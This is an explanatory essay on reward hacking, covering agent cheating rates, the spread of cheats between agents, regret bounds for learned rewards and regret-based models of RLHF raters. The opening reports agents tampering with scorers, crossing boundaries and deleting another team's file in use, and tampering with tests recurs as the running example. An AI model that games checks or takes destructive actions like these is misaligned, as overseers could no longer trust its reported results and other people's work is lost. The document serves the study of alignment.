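Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests that opened in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and explains that the test counts as cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The low rates suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, but we can't tell from these results which training rewards produced the high rates.

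A cheat can also spread from one agent to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 34% of those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected. This is a problem for any comparator that pools the best results of several agents, because one successful cheat raises the standard for all of them.

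### Low error and high regret

When nobody can write a grader, developers often train a reward model on examples scored by people, then check its average error on other examples. A low average error doesn't guarantee low regret.

Suppose one in 1,000 programs in the test data tampers with its tests. The reward model gives that program 1.0 instead of 0 and scores the others correctly, so its average error on this data is 0.001. But the agent chooses which programs to write, so if it maximises this reward, it tampers every time and has a true regret of 0.7.

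Better coverage limits the damage. Let e be the average error, and suppose every option makes up at least a share d of the test data. Then an agent that picks the option with the highest learned reward has

true regret ≤ e / d.

This holds because the model rates the agent's choice at least as highly as the option that is really best. Its errors on the two options must therefore add up to at least the true difference between them, which is the regret. Each error counts towards the average with a weight of at least d, so d times the regret can't exceed e.

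With an error e of 0.001 and coverage d of 10%, the regret is at most 0.01. At 1% coverage the limit is 0.1, and at 0.1% it is 1, which rules nothing out. Dividing by a small fraction is also why the corner-seeking mouse's mistakes could stay hidden when distinguishing levels were rare. So for fixed coverage, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any error above zero, some mix of test data would hide a disastrous flaw, because the flawed option can be rare enough in that data to keep the error that small.

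The problem is worse with real programs, because there are so many possible programs that most will never appear in any test set, and d is then zero. Developers could add examples of tampering, if they think of it. They could also score the programs that the agent writes after training. If the agent tampered every time, the new data would be full of examples of the flaw, and a person who scored those programs correctly would find it at once.

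Keeping the agent near a reference policy helps in a similar way. If the agent writes no program more than C times as often as it appears in the test data, its average error is at most C × e. Suppose the data come from a base model that tampers one time in 1,000 and otherwise writes the best honest program. A KL penalty of weight β reweights each program's probability by exp(reward / β), as before.

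| Penalty weight β | Share of tampering after training | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 29% | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 96% | 0.03 |

At a weight of 0.1, tampering becomes about 20 times as common, so the average error is about 0.02. The penalty works at that weight but has hardly any effect at 0.03. The right weight depends on the size of an undiscovered flaw.

### A set of possible rewards

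A designer who doubts the grader can consider several possible rewards, as Regan and Boutilier do. Their comparator is the best policy for each reward, so it tampers if the true reward for tampering is 1.0 and works honestly if it is 0.

| Plan | Regret if tampering is worth 1.0 | Regret if it is worth 0 | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Tampering | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

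If the agent must pick one plan, minimax regret and maximin return both select honest work here. If it can randomise, maximin still selects honest work every time, but minimax regret selects tampering 30% of the time, because this lowers the maximum regret to 0.21, which is the regret under both rewards. Minimax regret counts a missed chance to tamper as a loss because the grader might be right.

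The same property is an advantage when the cautious option achieves little. Suppose an agent can tidy some documentation, which is worth 0.1, or build a feature worth anything from 0.05 to 0.9. Maximin favours tidying, because its worst return is 0.05 higher. But the maximum regret is 0.8 for tidying and only 0.05 for building, so minimax regret strongly favours building the feature.

Asking questions then shrinks the set of possible rewards. Regan and Boutilier start with a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each action in each state. The program picks one of these rewards and asks whether it is above the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range. To choose which reward to ask about, their better method weights each range by how often the current policy, or the adversary's comparator, would collect that reward. The program doesn't ask about a reward that neither policy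 ever collects, because its value can't affect the current regret.

In the tampering example, one question is enough. If the designer answers that tampering is worth less than 0.5, honest work is best under every remaining reward, so its regret is zero even though half of the original range is still possible.

The experiments show this on a larger scale. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, although the total width of the ranges was still 67.8% of its original size. Always halving the widest range cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, the regret-based program asked questions about 12% of the 900 rewards, while a version based on maximin asked questions about 68% and produced worse policies.

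The users in these experiments were simulated and always answered correctly. A real designer who hasn't thought of tampering might answer "yes" when the program asks whether passing all the tests is worth at least 0.5. The program would then discard the true reward, and the bound on regret would no longer apply to it.

### Caution from disagreement

A program can learn the set instead of getting it from a designer. In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues train many neural networks to predict the same observed rewards. The networks agree on familiar situations but may disagree on new ones. The method repeatedly samples N of the networks and improves the policy's return under the k that give it the lowest return. This is ordinary averaging when k equals N, and close to maximin return when k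 is 1 and N is large. The objective has no comparator, although the algorithm uses a form of regret internally to update the policy.

In the first test, an agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 for a wrong answer. It can also ask for help, which always earns 0.25. After training, the agent saw pictures of clothing. An agent that relied on one network asked for help on less than 2% of these pictures. The most cautious version, with k = 1 and N = 20, asked on 29% when it had to do well on average over all the pictures, and on 89% when the algorithm handled each picture separately. It still named 96% to 99% of new digits correctly.

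A second test used a small driving game. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. When they later appeared on the road, ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed, while the more cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. Some networks had extended the penalty for hitting obstacles in a ditch to those on the road, and the method gave those networks extra weight.

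Data coverage also matters. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, the agents that were meant to be cautious didn't ask for help more often. The networks had too little data to learn that asking always gives the same reward. The researchers also assume that the agent knows exactly how the world responds to its actions, so it is uncertain only about the rewards.

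Disagreement between networks can reveal missing data but not wrong data. If the grader gave 1.0 to every tampering program in the training set, all the networks would learn to predict 1.0 for tampering, and the agent would tamper with confidence because their predictions agreed.

### Why inferred rewards need a reference point

These networks learned from observed rewards, so they learned the level of the rewards as well as the differences between them. Methods that infer a reward from choices may learn only the differences. Inverse reward design, for example, treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environments, and looks for other rewards that would explain the same choice. Adding a constant to the return of every plan doesn't change which plan is best, so the designer's choice can't reveal the constant.

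The constant makes no difference with one candidate reward, but with two it can change the result of a maximin rule. In the earlier example, tampering is worth 1.0 under one view of the grader and 0 under the other, while honest work is worth 0.7 under both. If we add 1 to every return under the second view, honest work is worth 0.7 or 1.7, and tampering is worth 1.0 under both. Maximin now favours tampering, although the ranking of the two plans under each candidate reward is unchanged.

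Subtracting a reference plan's return under each candidate removes the constant, because that return contains it too. The rule then depends on which reference the designer picks. The table shows each return after the subtraction.

| Reference plan | Honest work, grader right | Honest work, grader wrong | Tampering, grader right | Tampering, grader wrong | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
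| None, with 1 added when the grader is wrong | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tampering |
| An empty program, truly worth 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | Honest work |
| The current agent, which tampers | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | Tampering |
| The best plan for each candidate | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | Honest work |

Maximising the lowest result is the same as minimising the largest regret when the reference is the best plan for each candidate. If the current agent is the reference instead, this rule excludes any option that risks a loss of 0.3, so a system that already tampers will keep tampering.

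A reference point doesn't put the candidate rewards on a common scale. Multiplying all of one candidate's returns by 3 doesn't change its best plan, but it triples its regrets. If the designer does this to the candidate that favours tampering, honest work has a regret of 0.9 under that candidate, compared with 0.7 for tampering under the other, and minimax regret now picks tampering. The designer has to set a common scale some other way, such as by making a particular outcome worth 1 under every candidate.

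Adding a constant to the reward at each step causes further trouble when episodes vary in length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 for each step it takes to reach a goal. If every step earned 1 instead, the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. Subtracting a comparator's return doesn't cancel a per-step constant unless the agent and the comparator take the same number of steps.

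### The comparator in a rater's mind

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person often sees two short pieces of behaviour, called segments, and says which is better. The usual model assumes that the rater adds up the reward within each segment, a sum called the partial return. Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge regret instead. In a world without chance, the regret of a segment is

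V*(start) − [reward during the segment + V*(end)],

where V* is the best return available from a state. The probability that the rater prefers segment A to segment B is then

1 / (1 + exp(regret of A − regret of B)).

Suppose each step has a reward of −1. One segment moves two steps towards the goal and the other moves two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will be evenly split. The first segment has no regret and the second has a regret of 4, since the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the first.

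The comparator is an optimal policy that takes over from the agent at the start of the segment. Like external regret, this measure therefore ignores any earlier mistakes that led the agent to that starting state.

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van earns money for reaching its destination and loses money for hitting sheep. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Prediction error, measured as average log loss, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences, though both models did well with many. The people knew the rules and the payoffs, so the study offers modest evidence about raters who judge an unfamiliar agent's work.

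In theory, preferences based on regret can also reveal the best action when preferences based on partial return don't. Suppose an agent can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. A rater who consistently prefers higher partial returns will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10, so these preferences don't reveal the best action. A rater who judges regret would prefer the gamble to the safe option when the prize is 11, even after seeing it lose. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences of this kind over every pair of segments are always enough to recover the set of optimal policies.

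### Mistaking regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if raters judge regret but the training program assumes they judge partial return, the program learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of the reward. An action's optimal advantage is the negative of its regret. In the example where every step has a true reward of −1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2.

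Mistaking the advantage for the reward does little harm if the program learns the advantage exactly. The best action in each state then earns 0 and all others earn less, so the best policy stays the same. That policy also becomes easier to learn, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward.

Both errors in the learned reward and a constant added to it can cause trouble. When all segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step fits the preferences equally well. Suppose the learned rewards are 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal now earns 1.5 and a step back earns −0.5, so an agent that paces back and forth gains 1 per round trip and never has to finish. If the rewards are too low, the agent may instead end the episode as soon as it can, even by failing.

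Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds, comparing agents that used the learned values as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest learned value. The two performed differently in 75 tests. In 73 of these, the direction of the difference depended on whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop, as they had predicted. Taking the highest-valued action avoids the problem because adding the same constant to every action's value doesn't change which is highest.

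A partial remedy is to include steps after the end of an episode, which always earn 0. These steps act as a reference point and pull the best value in each state part of the way towards 0. The researchers warn that an arbitrary bias towards or away from ending the episode often remains. This should worry anyone who relies on human feedback to make agents safe, because an agent can learn to prefer continuing or stopping when no rater expressed that preference.

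The rater may also have the wrong comparator in mind for the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that raters who judge against optimal behaviour can produce catastrophically bad policies, because the trained agent won't be optimal. Suppose a cliff path is worth 10 to a perfect walker and a longer road is worth 8. A rater who imagines a perfect walker prefers the first step onto the cliff path. But if the trained agent falls one time in five, and a fall is worth −50, the path is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. The paper proposes a model in which raters judge each action by what they believe the agent will be able to do afterwards. Under this model, a rater who expected the falls would choose the road.

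Regret-based methods can also be wrong about the policy that produced a segment. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that they often treat every recorded policy as if it were optimal, so a bad outcome caused by bad decisions can look like bad luck in a random environment. It proposes labeling each segment with the policy that produced it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the idea to language models trained with a KL penalty. This confusion doesn't arise in that setting, and the appeal of judging regret is instead that raters can give feedback on intermediate reasoning steps.

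Developers can also influence how raters judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to get people to judge by the standard the training program assumes. This can remove the mismatch between the rater and the model, but the rater still has to recognise good work. A rater who sees only that all the tests passed will prefer the tampered program, and a training program that models this rater perfectly will learn that honest work has a regret of 0.3.
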